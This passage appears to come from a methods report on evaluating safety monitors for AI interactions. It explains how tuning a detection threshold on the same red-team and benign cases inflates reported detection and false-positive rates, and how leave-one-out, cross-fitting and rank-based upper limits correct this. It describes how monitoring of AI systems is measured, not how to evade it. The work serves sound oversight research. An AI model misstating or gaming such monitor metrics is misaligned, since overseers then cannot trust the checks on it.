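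If the developer sets the threshold from the attack scores instead, any bias is in the detection rate and can go in either direction. In the running example, the threshold is the 46th-highest of 50 attack scores, and the developer reports 90% detection. The expected rate on new attacks is 46/51, or 90.2%, so the reported rate is very slightly too low. But a developer who wants as few false alarms as possible would raise the threshold to just below the 45th-highest attack score. The monitor would still catch 45 of the 50 attacks, but its expected detection rate on new ones would drop to 45/51, or 88.2%.

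### Maximising Youden's J for a useless monitor

Tuning can bias the reported rates more when the developer searches every threshold for the largest J, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The extreme case is a useless monitor, whose scores for attacks and benign cases come from the same distribution, so its true J is zero at every threshold.

Suppose the developer has *n* attacks and *n* benign cases, sorts all 2*n* scores from highest to lowest, and lowers the threshold past them one at a time. Each attack the threshold passes adds 1/*n* to J, and each benign case subtracts 1/*n*. J starts at zero, rises and falls along the way, and ends at zero, and the developer reports the highest value it reached.

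If a monitor cannot tell attacks from benign cases, its scores are equally likely to put two attacks (A) and two benign cases (B) in any of six orders. AABB gives a maximum J of 1. ABAB, ABBA and BAAB each give 1/2, and BABA and BBAA give 0. The average maximum J is 5/12, or about 0.42.

For larger *n*, the orders can be counted with a standard trick. Take an order in which J reaches at least *k*/*n*, and swap attacks and benign cases in everything after the point where J first gets there. The result is an order with *n* + *k* attacks and *n* − *k* benign cases, and each such order arises in exactly one way. There are C(2*n*, *n* + *k*) of them, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The chance of reaching *k*/*n* is therefore C(2*n*, *n* + *k*)/C(2*n*, *n*). Adding these chances for *k* = 1 to *n* and dividing by *n* gives

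expected maximum J = (4ⁿ/C(2*n*, *n*) − 1)/(2*n*).

For *n* = 50, the formula gives 0.116, so the developer of a useless monitor would on average report a detection rate nearly 12 percentage points above its false-positive rate. For larger samples, the formula is close to 0.89/√*n*, so halving the bias takes four times as many cases.

Setting the threshold by a false-alarm budget inflates the reported rates much less. With 100 benign cases and a 1% budget, a useless monitor would on average show 1.98% detection at a reported 1% false-positive rate, a J of only 0.0098.

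### How fast the optimism shrinks for a monitor that works

A working monitor has a best threshold, and the true J decreases on either side of it. This limits how far the developer can be misled by chance, and the limit can be roughly estimated.

A smooth curve is almost flat near its peak, so moving the threshold a small distance *d* from the best one lowers the true J by an amount proportional to *d*². The J measured on the sample also changes by chance, but only because of cases that score between the two thresholds. There are about *nd* of these (leaving out constants), and the random surplus of attacks over benign cases among them is of order √(*nd*). Dividing by *n* gives a chance gain in J of order √(*d*/*n*).

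When *d* is very small, the gain possible by chance is larger than the loss of *d*², so the threshold with the highest measured J is usually some distance from the best one. The gain and loss are equal when *d*² = √(*d*/*n*), or *d* = *n*^(−1/3), where the gain is of order *n*^(−2/3). Eight times as many cases should therefore halve the typical error in the threshold and cut the optimism to a quarter.

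Statisticians call this cube-root behaviour. Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, proved a general theorem with the same two powers of *n* for a broad class of statistics that maximise a quantity computed from a sample. For J itself, Hsieh and Turnbull (1996), in *Nonparametric Methods for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, found that *n* times the mean squared error of the tuned J equals a constant plus a remainder of order *n*^(−1/3). A bias of order *n*^(−2/3) contributes a term of that size, since *n* × (*n*^(−2/3))² = *n*^(−1/3). The constant comes from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks more slowly than the bias and so dominates in large samples.

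Simulations agree fairly well with the predicted rate. *Semiparametric Inference of the Youden Index and the Optimal Cutoff Point* (Yuan, Li and Wu, 2020) reports simulations that drew 1,000 pairs of samples for each of several sample sizes and values of the best achievable J. The table gives the results in hundredths of J. Its top row comes from the exact formula for a useless monitor.

| Best achievable J | 50 cases per group | 100 per group | 200 per group |
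|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

For the working tests, doubling the sample divides the bias by between 1.45 and 1.65. The cube-root argument predicts 1.59.

The table slightly understates the optimism because it compares the reported J with the best achievable J. Tuning usually misses the best threshold, so the tuned threshold's true J is lower than that. For the running example, with 50 attacks, 100 benign cases and a reported J of 0.86, the simulations suggest that the best achievable J is about 0.03 below the reported one and that the tuned threshold's true J is perhaps another 0.01 lower, or around 0.82. This is a rough guide, since the simulated scores followed gamma distributions and a real monitor's may not.

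Resampling the same cases to get a confidence interval does not solve the problem. When the best J was 0.4 and each group had 50 cases, Yuan and colleagues' 95% bootstrap intervals for the tuned J contained the true value only 79% of the time. With 200 cases per group, they still contained it only 83.5% of the time.

The cube-root argument applies to any smooth weighted combination of the two error rates, including the kind of weighted average Kramár and colleagues minimised. It does not apply when the developer sets the threshold to meet a false-alarm budget, because the developer isn't searching for an optimum.

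### What the threshold and the option have in common

Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, gives a formula that identifies the common cause. Take *N* cases, each with a true label *y* of 0 or 1, and fit a rule that predicts each label as *ŷ*, also 0 or 1. Now imagine drawing new labels for the same cases. If the error rate is the share of wrong predictions, its expected optimism is

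(2/*N*) × the sum over all cases of Cov(*y*, *ŷ*).

The proof starts from the fact that a prediction is wrong exactly when *y* + *ŷ* − 2*yŷ* equals 1. The old and new labels have the same average, so only the product *yŷ* can make the two error rates differ on average. The mean of that product equals the product of the means for new labels, because the rule was not tuned on them, and is larger for old labels by the covariance of *y* and *ŷ*.

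Efron's opening example fits a logistic regression to 100 kicks by a professional football kicker, predicting from the distance whether each kick would succeed. The model got 31 wrong. The estimated optimism was only 1.2 percentage points, because the model fitted just two parameters to 100 kicks. When Efron refitted the model to a random 20 of the kicks, it got eight wrong, and the estimated optimism rose to 6.6 points.

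We can check the formula against the useless monitor. With equal numbers of attacks and benign cases, the error rate is (1 − J)/2, so an optimism of 0.116 in J is 0.058 in the error rate. By Efron's formula, the average covariance between a case's label and the monitor's verdict on it must be 0.029. This covariance exists only because the developer used the labels to pick the threshold. Look-ahead bias is also a covariance, between the decision to continue on a path and that path's later payoff. In both examples, the outcome of a case affects the rule used to judge that case. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) calls the covariances in this kind of formula "self-influence terms".

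Efron's formula applies when the same inputs get new labels, but new interactions also have new scores. This makes no difference for the useless monitor, because its true error rate is one half at every threshold. For a working monitor, the formula explains where the optimism comes from but may not give its exact size on new interactions.

*MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning* (Langaas, 2023) shows that when least squares fits *M* coefficients to *N* points, self-influence makes the squared error measured on those points too low by an average of 2*Mσ*²/*N*, where *σ*² is the variance of the noise. Look-ahead bias depends on the same ratio, *M*/*N*. *Leave-One-Out Least Square Monte Carlo Algorithm for Pricing American Options* (Woo, Liu and Choi, 2018) notes that Carriere predicted in 1996 that this bias would shrink like 1/*N*.

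Tuning one threshold on the test data is enough to produce optimism of order *n*^(−2/3) in J. The regression formula might suggest only about 1/*N*, because a threshold is a single parameter, and Kramár and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they swept thresholds on their test data. But Langaas points out that the formula does not hold in general when the measure is a count of errors.

| Method | Optimism shrinks like | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
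|---|---|---|
| Threshold from a false-alarm budget | 1/*m* | 10 times as many benign cases |
| Exercise rule from regression | *M*/*N* | 10 times as many paths |
| Largest J, working monitor | *n*^(−2/3) | about 32 times as many cases |
| Largest J, useless monitor | *n*^(−1/2) | 100 times as many cases |

A developer who maximises J reports the same number they maximised, whereas an analyst using Longstaff-Schwartz regression minimises the squared error of a smooth curve and then reports the average payoff. If the analyst skipped the regression and chose the exercise boundary with the highest average payoff on the simulated paths, the cube-root argument would apply to the option price as well.

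Yuan and colleagues' own method fits a smooth model of how the score distributions of two groups differ (diseased and healthy patients in their study, attack and benign cases for a monitor) and calculates the threshold from that model. When the best J was 0.4, this method overstated it by 2.4% with 50 cases per group and 0.4% with 200, compared with 16.4% and 6.8% for direct maximisation. The simulation favoured the method because the model had the correct form, which a developer would not usually know for a monitor's scores.

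### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose the cut-off for a diagnostic test, and they have studied it for longer. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection* (*Clinical Chemistry*, 2008) describes the mechanisms and magnitude of the bias, and solutions to it. Later simulations measured the bias in both artificial data and real patient records.

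Cilluffo, Fasola and colleagues (2019), in *Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis*, simulated 1,000 samples for each of many combinations of sample size, disease prevalence and score distribution. They chose the cut-off for each sample by maximising J. In one combination, each sample had 50 people, 60% of them diseased on average, and the mean scores of the diseased and healthy groups were two standard deviations apart. Sensitivity, the medical name for the detection rate, was 86.6% in the tuning sample, but the true value for the chosen cut-offs was 83.8%. Specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, was 87.4% in the tuning sample, against a true value of 81.6%.

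These figures correspond to a reported J of 0.740 and a true J of 0.654. The best cut-off in this population has a J of 0.683, so about two-thirds of the gap between the two is performance that no cut-off could achieve. The rest comes from choosing a cut-off that is worse than the best one.

Specificity had twice the bias of sensitivity, probably because the healthy group was smaller. At the best cut-off for J, the two groups' scores are equally dense, so the random error in each group's rate near that point is larger for the smaller group, and choosing the cut-off that maximises J inflates that group's rate more. Monitor developers usually have fewer attacks than benign cases. In the running example, with half as many attacks as benign cases, roughly two-thirds of the optimism in J should be in the detection rate.

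In *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*, Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021) used real records from 13,255 people who had taken the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a questionnaire scored in whole numbers. In the full database, J was largest when a score of 11 or more counted as positive. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, tuned the cut-off on each sample, and compared the results with those from the full database.

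| Sample size | Range of chosen cut-offs | Samples that chose 11 | Error in sensitivity | Error in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 17 | 30% | +6.5 points | −1.3 points |
| 200 | 6 to 16 | 35% | +4.2 | −1.1 |
| 500 | 6 to 14 | 53% | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 8 to 13 | 71% | +1.4 | −1.0 |

The figure for samples of 100 is close to the 6.4 points in the similar simulation of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9. The reported specificity was slightly too low. This can happen because tuning maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity in the sample, not each rate separately. Samples where the chosen cut-off was below 11 would tend to gain sensitivity and lose specificity. Adding the two errors gives the overstatement of J, which falls from 5.2 points at a sample size of 100 to 0.4 at 1,000.

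The bias fell faster than the cube-root argument predicts. Ten times as many cases should divide it by 4.6, but here they divided it by about 13, though that ratio is imprecise because the smaller bias is rounded. The argument depends on the threshold being able to move by tiny amounts. A questionnaire has only a few plausible cut-offs, and once a sample is large enough to identify the best one, tuning can gain little by chance. Activation probes give continuous scores, so the slower predicted rate is the better guide for them.

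Published results can have this bias without showing any sign of it. Cilluffo and colleagues discuss a Brazilian study of a questionnaire for children with asthma and rhinitis, which reported a sensitivity of 100% at one cut-off and a specificity of 93% at another. The researchers calculated both rates from the same children's answers they had used to choose the cut-offs. Of five studies of such questionnaires that Cilluffo and colleagues cite, only one appears to have set aside part of its sample for testing.

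Medical journals deal with this mainly through disclosure. Item 12 of *STARD 2015*, the current version of the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, covers the cut-offs for a positive result, as *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* notes. Authors have to state whether they specified a cut-off in advance or chose it by exploring the data. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* (root-canal treatment) have the same requirement and explain that choosing a cut-off to maximise performance risks overestimating accuracy.

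The rule lets readers see whether a cut-off was fixed in advance or exploratory, but it does not forbid exploratory cut-offs or require a correction for the optimism. If researchers fixed the cut-off before seeing the data, they cannot have fitted it to chance features of the sample, so the choice of cut-off does not inflate the reported sensitivity and specificity, even in a small study. The same is true of a monitor's two rates if the developer fixes the threshold before scoring the red-team and benign cases used to test it.

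## Do leave-one-out and cross-fitting remove the optimism when cases are independent?

A developer with a new monitor often has no earlier data for setting a threshold and has to tune it on the test cases. If those cases are independent, leave-one-out and cross-fitting remove nearly all of the optimism, as long as the tuning rule behaves the same way in each round as it does on the full set, which is not true of some natural rules.

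### Running the two procedures

In each round, the developer leaves out one part of the cases (or a single case, in leave-one-out), applies the tuning rule to the rest, and tests the resulting threshold on what was left out. For cross-fitting, it is best to shuffle the benign cases and the attacks separately and divide each evenly among the parts, so that every part has the same mix. The monitor scores each case only once and each round only re-sorts the scores, so the procedure needs no shortcut like the leverage formula used in option pricing. If the developer also used these cases to choose anything besides the threshold, such as the monitor's prompt, every round must repeat that choice too.

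### Why leave-one-out works for a ranked threshold

Suppose the rule is to put the threshold at the *r*-th highest benign score, and no scores tie.

When a benign case ranked *r*-th or higher is left out, the *r*-th highest of the remaining *m* − 1 scores is the one that originally ranked *r* + 1. The left-out case scored higher than that, so it raises an alarm.

If the case left out ranked below *r*, the top *r* scores all remain, so the threshold doesn't change. The case scored below that threshold, so it raises no alarm.

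Leave-one-out therefore counts exactly *r* false alarms and gives a false-positive rate of *r*/*m*. The in-sample count is *r* − 1.

A threshold at the *r*-th highest of *m* benign scores has an expected false-positive rate of *r*/(*m* + 1) on new cases. With *m* − 1 scores, the expected rate is *r*/*m*, which is exactly the leave-one-out estimate. Leave-one-out is therefore unbiased for a threshold set on *m* − 1 cases, and almost unbiased for the deployed threshold, which is set on all *m*.

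In the running example, *r* is 2 and the three highest benign scores are 0.93, 0.88 and 0.81. Leaving out either of the top two lowers the threshold to 0.81, and the left-out case raises an alarm. In the other 98 rounds, the threshold is 0.88 and the left-out case raises no alarm. The leave-one-out false-alarm rate is therefore 2%, compared with an expected 1.98% on new cases and 1% in-sample.

Leaving out an attack does not affect the benign scores, so the detection rate is still 80%. The developer would report 80% detection at a 2% false-positive rate instead of 1%.

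The leave-one-out result *r*/*m* does not depend on the scores, so a developer could write down 2% before running the monitor. The formula *r*/(*m* + 1) is slightly more accurate, so leave-one-out adds nothing for this rule. It is more useful for rules without a formula, such as maximising Youden's J, but this simple case also shows how the method can fail.

### The rounding trap

Many developers would describe their rule as "allow at most 1% false alarms" rather than "use the second-highest benign score". With 100 benign cases, both rules allow one false alarm and give the same threshold. With 99, 1% is less than one case, so the 1% rule allows no false alarms and the threshold has to go at the highest remaining score.

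Leave-one-out then corrects neither the false-alarm rate nor the detection rate. When the benign case that scored 0.93 is left out, the threshold is 0.88 and that case raises an alarm. In every other round that leaves out a benign case, the threshold is 0.93 and there is no alarm. That makes one alarm in 100, or 1%, the same as the in-sample figure. The rounds that leave out an attack still have all 100 benign cases, so they use a threshold of 0.88 and the detection rate is still 80%.

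A larger sample doesn't prevent this. Whenever 1% of *m* is a whole number, leaving out one benign case reduces the permitted number of alarms by one, and leave-one-out gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

| Benign cases | In-sample | Leave-one-out, "at most 1%" | Leave-one-out, fixed rank | Expected on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% | 1.98% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1.98% | 1.98% | 1.96% |
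| 150 | 0.67% | 1.33% | 1.33% | 1.32% |
| 200 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.50% | 1.49% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.10% | 1.10% |

Adding one benign case to the first 100 nearly doubles the leave-one-out figure, although the monitor and its expected performance hardly change. Round sample sizes are the worst choice here, and developers tend to pick them.

Five-fold cross-fitting has a milder form of the same problem. Each round tunes on 80 benign cases, and 1% of 80 is less than one, so the threshold is set at the highest of the 80 scores. A new case exceeds it with probability 1/81, so the expected false-alarm rate is about 1.2%. But the developer would usually see exactly 1%. The highest-scoring case always raises an alarm when its part is set aside, and a second alarm occurs only if the second-highest-scoring case is in the same part, which happens in about one split in five.

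To correct leave-one-out, the developer can work out the rank once, on the full set, and keep it fixed in every round. This works less well for five-fold cross-fitting, because the second-highest of 80 scores is a noticeably lower threshold than the second-highest of 100, with an expected false-positive rate of 2/81, or 2.5%. With larger samples, the developer can scale the rank to match. The closest match to the 11th-highest of 1,000 scores is the ninth-highest of 800, which gives an expected rate of 1.12%, against a true 1.10% for the threshold set on all 1,000. With 100 cases, the matching rank would be 1.6, which isn't close to a whole number.

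The 1% from leave-one-out is a correct estimate of the false-positive rate for a threshold set at the highest of 99 benign scores, but the developer is deploying a different threshold.

### When leave-one-out overcorrects

Leave-one-out can also make a monitor look far worse than it is. For example, a rule could ignore the scores and flag everything if attacks outnumber benign cases in the tuning set, and nothing otherwise. The developer tests this rule on 50 attacks and 50 benign cases.

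Leaving out an attack leaves 49 attacks and 50 benign cases. Attacks are not the majority, so the rule flags nothing and misses the left-out attack. Leaving out a benign case leaves 50 attacks and 49 benign cases, so the rule flags everything, including the left-out benign case. After 100 rounds the detection rate is 0% and the false-positive rate is 100%, so J is −1, the worst possible value. On the full set there is no majority, so the deployed rule flags nothing and its true J is zero. The in-sample detection and false-positive rates are both 0%, which is correct for the deployed rule.

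Leave-one-out is unbiased only if the case left out, including its label, is independent of the others. Here the developer fixed the totals at 50 and 50, so the labels of any 99 cases determine the label of the last one. If a coin toss had decided each label, only 8% of samples would have an exact 50–50 split. Leave-one-out would still give 0% accuracy in those samples, but it would give slightly more than 50% in the others, and the average would be the correct 50%. Developers usually decide how many attacks to collect, so the labels in a red-team set are usually not independent.

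*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) studies this problem in models that predict a label. With *N* cases, the share of positives in the training set is 1/(*N* − 1) lower when the held-out case is positive than when it is negative. This difference is tiny in a large sample, but it is always enough to reveal the held-out label. A dummy model that outputs the negative of the average training label therefore gets a perfect AUROC under leave-one-out, whatever the data.

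For most real models, the error goes in the other direction, because their predictions tend towards the average training label. That average is slightly lower when the left-out case is positive, so positives get slightly lower scores. On random data, where a fair test should give an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 and random forests 0.48. The effect was small on most of the published medical analyses that Austin and colleagues repeated. For example, correcting it raised the AUROC for predicting premature birth from 0.692 to 0.697. The effect was larger when the signal was weak.

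These experiments refitted the whole model in every round. If the developer retunes only the threshold, the monitor's scores stay the same, and the problem can arise only if the tuning rule depends on the balance of attacks and benign cases, for example by choosing the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes.

The useless monitor with two attacks (A) and two benign cases (B) illustrates the difference. The six possible orders of these cases are equally likely. When the developer uses all four cases, making the fewest mistakes and maximising J give the same threshold. The table shows what happens when the developer leaves out one case at a time, sets the threshold at the highest score the rule leaves unflagged, and breaks ties in favour of fewer alarms.

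| Order | J on all four cases | Leave-one-out J, largest-J rule | Leave-one-out J, fewest-mistakes rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ABAB | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| ABBA | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| BAAB | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| BABA | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| BBAA | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Average | 5/12 | 0 | −5/12 |

The true J is zero. The leave-one-out estimate is also zero on average when the developer maximises J, but it is 5/12 too low on average when the developer minimises mistakes. After an attack is left out, benign cases outnumber attacks by two to one, so the threshold with the fewest mistakes raises few alarms, and it is then tested on an attack. J compares rates instead of counts, so it gives the two kinds of case equal weight however many of each remain.

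The zero in the third column holds for any equal number of attacks and benign cases (at least two of each), not only for the four cases here. Whichever kind of case is left out, the threshold with the largest J is equally likely to fall at any position among the remaining scores. Left-out attacks and left-out benign cases therefore raise alarms equally often.

Keeping the mix of cases constant solves the problem for any rule. Austin and colleagues do this by removing a random case of the opposite label along with each case they test. In the majority example, that leaves 49 cases of each label in every round, so the rule flags nothing and J is zero, as it should be.

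Cross-fitting has the same effect if every part has exactly the same mix of positive and negative cases. When Austin and colleagues left out five cases at a time, the bias disappeared if 20% or 40% of cases were positive, but not if 10% or 30% were, because 10% and 30% of five aren't whole numbers. The running example meets this condition, since each of its five parts contains 10 attacks and 20 benign cases.

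Adjusting the scores afterwards is a riskier fix. In an earlier version of their paper, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) tried rescaling each round's predictions using the model's predictions on its training data. For a nearest-neighbour model on random data, this raised the AUROC above 0.8 when one label was much rarer than the other.

### Simulated tests with Youden's J

For a monitor that works, no simple formula gives the exact optimism in J, but we can check by simulation whether cross-fitting removes it. Cilluffo and colleagues did this alongside their simulations of tuned medical cut-offs. The table shows the share of people misclassified for the combination described earlier (50 people per sample, group means two standard deviations apart). "True" is the average error rate of the chosen cut-offs in the whole population, and the last column is the standard deviation of the estimate over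 1,000 samples.

| Method | Estimated error | True error | Standard deviation of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune and test on all 50 | 13.1% | 17.1% | 4.8 points |
| Tune on two-thirds, test on the rest | 17.4% | 17.5% | 9.8 |
| Tune on half, test on the rest | 17.8% | 17.7% | 8.4 |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 17.1% | 17.1% | 6.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 17.0% | 17.1% | 7.2 |

All four methods that keep tuning and test cases apart remove the bias. Cross-fitting loses the least precision, and it keeps the better cut-off because the final tuning uses all 50 people. The estimated J is 0.652 with five folds and 0.655 with leave-one-out, compared with a true value of 0.654 and an in-sample estimate of 0.740.

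Removing the bias makes the estimate noisier. The in-sample error has the smallest standard deviation in the table, but it is centred on the wrong value. Its root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise, is 6.2 points, about the same as for five-fold cross-fitting (6.3) and lower than for leave-one-out (7.2). In samples this small, cross-fitting does not bring a typical estimate closer to the truth, but its errors no longer all tend to make the test look better than it is, and they average out over many samples.

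The same researchers applied these methods to asthma and rhinitis questionnaires completed by 112 Italian children. When they tuned the cut-off on half of the children, sensitivity was 91% in that half (ten of 11 children with uncontrolled asthma) and 78% in the other (seven of nine). Five-fold cross-fitting and leave-one-out both gave 75% on the full group. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the drop between the halves, although it looks like optimism.

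### What the estimate refers to

The pooled rates from cross-fitting describe several thresholds, each set on fewer cases than the one the developer deploys.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, distinguish two quantities that a cross-validated figure might refer to: the error of the particular rule fitted to the data at hand, and the average error of rules that the same procedure would produce from many fresh datasets. Cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the second, but for rules fitted to training sets of the smaller size left after holding out one fold.

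Tuning on fewer cases makes the estimate slightly pessimistic. For the ranked threshold with leave-one-out, the difference is 0.02 percentage points (2% against 1.98%). For J, the loss from missing the best threshold shrinks like *n*^(−2/3), so tuning on four-fifths of the cases makes that loss about 16% larger. In the running example the loss was about 0.01, so five-fold cross-fitting would understate J by roughly 0.002.

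A more important limitation is that the estimate describes average performance, not the performance of the deployed threshold. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the inputs. An analyst therefore can't learn from cross-validation whether a particular fit came out better or worse than usual. A different dataset with the same inputs and new outcomes would give an equally good estimate of that model's error. They show that the same limitation applies to the bootstrap and to a single split followed by refitting on all the data.

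The ranked threshold is an even simpler example. Its true false-positive rate varies from one set of benign cases to another, but with 100 cases and *r* = 2, leave-one-out always gives an estimate of 2%. That estimate matches the average true rate, but it doesn't show whether a particular developer's threshold has a rate above or below that average.

A fresh test set allows this distinction because it tests the deployed threshold directly. When there are too few cases to hold any back, cross-fitting can estimate how well a tuning procedure works, and reports should describe it that way.

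### How uncertain the estimate is

The usual margin of error for a rate assumes that the cases are independent. Even when they are, cross-fitting makes their outcomes dependent, because each case is tested once and also helps set the thresholds for the others.

Bengio and Grandvalet show that only three numbers determine the variance of a cross-validated average. With *N* cases in parts of *g* cases each, it is

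*σ*²/*N* + (*g* − 1)*ω*/*N* + (*N* − *g*)*γ*/*N*,

where *σ*² is the variance of a single outcome, *ω* is the covariance between two outcomes in the same part and *γ* is the covariance between outcomes in different parts. The usual formula keeps only the first term.

Their main theorem is that no formula based on the outcomes of one cross-validation run can estimate this variance without bias for every possible distribution. Any such formula must be a weighted sum of products of outcomes. To match the variance, the weights on the three kinds of product must total 1/*N*, (*g* − 1)/*N* and (*N* − *g*)/*N*, which add up to 1. But each product also contains the square of the unknown mean, which cancels only if the weights add up to 0. No weights can meet both requirements, whether in leave-one-out or with any other number of parts. Running more random splits of the same data doesn't help, because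 the splits are not independent samples.

The variance can still be known for a particular rule without contradicting the theorem. For the ranked threshold, leave-one-out always gives *r*/*m*, so its variance is zero. Exactly two of the 100 outcomes must be alarms, which makes them as negatively correlated as 100 equally correlated outcomes can be.

In other examples the outcomes are positively correlated and the usual margin of error is too small. Bates and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 90 cases with 1,000 features. Their intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 10%. Fitting that model is a much harder problem than tuning a single threshold.

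Cilluffo and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the usual standard error formula for thresholds. With 50 people and a true error of 17.1%, the formula gives a standard error of 5.3 points, but the estimates' actual standard deviation was 6.3 points with five-fold cross-fitting and 7.2 with leave-one-out. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would contain the average true error about 90% of the time with five folds and 85% with leave-one-out. In a similar combination with 200 people, the formula gives 2.6 points and the actual standard deviations were 3.1 and 3.7, so the formula was still too low by a similar proportion. Cilluffo and colleagues' interval for the Italian questionnaire, an error of 14% to 30%, matches the usual formula, so it is probably somewhat too narrow.

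Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation on many subsamples to estimate how far its error estimate typically is from the true error. In many of their examples, this brought the coverage of confidence intervals close to the intended level. The method requires many more model fits, which take a lot of computation for a large model but very little for a threshold on scores that already exist.

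### How many parts to use

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, argue that the common advice that leave-one-out has little bias but high variance, because its tuning sets overlap almost completely, is misleading. They split the variance into two components. Sampling variance comes from the draw of the cases and depends only on the size of the tuning set. Split noise comes from the random division into parts, and leave-one-out has none, because there is only one way to leave out each case in turn.

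Under their conditions, the main term of the variance is the same for any number of parts, and leave-one-out usually has the smallest variance overall. One condition is that sampling variance does not rise as the tuning set grows, which they expect of any well-behaved learning method.

A threshold tuned to maximise J seems to break that condition. In Cilluffo and colleagues' simulations, leave-one-out was consistently more variable than five-fold cross-fitting (7.2 points against 6.3 in the table above). Leave-one-out has no split noise, so the sampling variance must have been higher with 49 tuning cases than with 40. This is probably because J often has several nearly equal peaks, and leaving out one case can make the threshold jump from one peak to another. The thresholds in five-fold cross-fitting differ more from one another, so their errors partly average out.

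The best number of parts therefore depends on the rule. For a ranked threshold, leave-one-out with the rank held fixed has no variance and almost no bias, and using five parts is worse on both counts. For J, five or ten parts, each with the same mix of cases, are better. The developer can also repeat the procedure with new random splits and average the results, which takes little time when only the threshold changes. O'Connell and Speiser show that repetition reduces the split noise in proportion to the number of repeats but does not reduce the sampling variance, because every repeat uses the same attacks.

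They also find that standard *K*-fold splitting is more efficient than repeatedly drawing a random test set. Random draws test some cases more often than others, and this uneven weighting adds noise.

### Cross-fitting in econometrics and in valuing policies

O'Connell and Speiser trace *K*-fold cross-validation to work by Stone and Geisser in the mid-1970s. The name "cross-fitting" became standard through a 2018 econometrics paper by Chernozhukov and colleagues, *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*. Economists use the technique for a somewhat different purpose.

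Suppose an economist wants to know how much a training course raises earnings. People who enrol differ from those who don't in age, education and other characteristics, so the economist uses machine learning to predict both earnings and enrolment from these characteristics, then compares what the predictions leave unexplained. If the models are applied to the same people they were fitted to, their predictions partly follow each person's random variation, which distorts the comparison. The economist therefore fits the models on one part of the sample, applies them to another, swaps the parts and combines the results.

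The economist reports the effect of the course and uses the predictions only to estimate it. Chernozhukov and colleagues also choose the final formula so that small errors in the predictions barely affect the estimate. With good enough predictions and a large sample, this makes ordinary confidence intervals valid. A monitor developer can't assume the same, because the threshold itself is being tested. Small errors in the threshold also barely affect J near its peak, but the simulations above suggest that 50 or even 200 cases are too few to rely on this.

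Valuing a learned policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is closer to the developer's problem. A doctor might learn from trial data which patients to treat and then want to know how much good that rule would do. The exercise rule for an option is also a policy. Woo and colleagues suggest their leave-one-out method could also value energy projects, life insurance and annuities in which the holder makes choices over time.

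They also explain why the two errors in an option's price have different consequences for a bank that buys it. If the price is low because the exercise rule is imperfect, the bank isn't harmed, because it can earn back what it paid by hedging and following that rule. Its main risk is losing the deal to a competitor with a better rule and a higher bid. If look-ahead bias inflates the price, the bank never earns the extra value, which gradually disappears from its books as the option nears expiry.

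A tuned monitor has the same two gaps. In the running example, the reported J is about 0.04 higher than the tuned threshold's true J. A better threshold could achieve 0.01 of that difference, but no threshold could achieve the other 0.03. Cross-fitting estimates the tuned threshold's true J, so the developer learns what to expect from the tuning procedure in use, not what the monitor could achieve with an ideal threshold.

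## Can a threshold carry a guarantee instead of an estimate?

Cross-fitting estimates how well a tuning procedure does on average, but a developer deploys one particular threshold, which may do worse than average. If the developer sets the threshold at a given rank among the benign scores, they can calculate an upper limit that the true false-positive rate will exceed only one time in 20. This calculation needs no additional cases, but the developer must have fixed the monitor before scoring the cases that set the threshold and chosen the rank without looking at the scores.

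### An upper limit from the benign cases

In the running example, the threshold is 0.88, the second-highest of 100 benign scores. Exactly 1% of all benign interactions from the same source score above some unknown cutoff, so each of the 100 cases has a 1% chance of doing so. If at most one does, the second-highest score is no higher than the cutoff, and the threshold's true false-positive rate is at least 1%. The chance that no case scores above the cutoff is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance that exactly one does is also 37%. The threshold that the developer reports at 1% therefore has a 74% chance of a true rate of 1% or more.

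Repeating this calculation for every other rate gives the distribution of the true rate, which is a Beta distribution with parameters *r* and *m* − *r* + 1. Its mean is the expected rate on new cases, *r*/(*m* + 1), and its 95th percentile is the upper limit. For *r* = 2 and *m* = 100, the upper limit is 4.66%.

The same benign cases can be used to set the threshold and to calculate an upper limit on its false-positive rate, because the calculation already accounts for the threshold being one of their scores. Like the expected rate, the limit depends only on the ranks of the scores, and ties only make it conservative.

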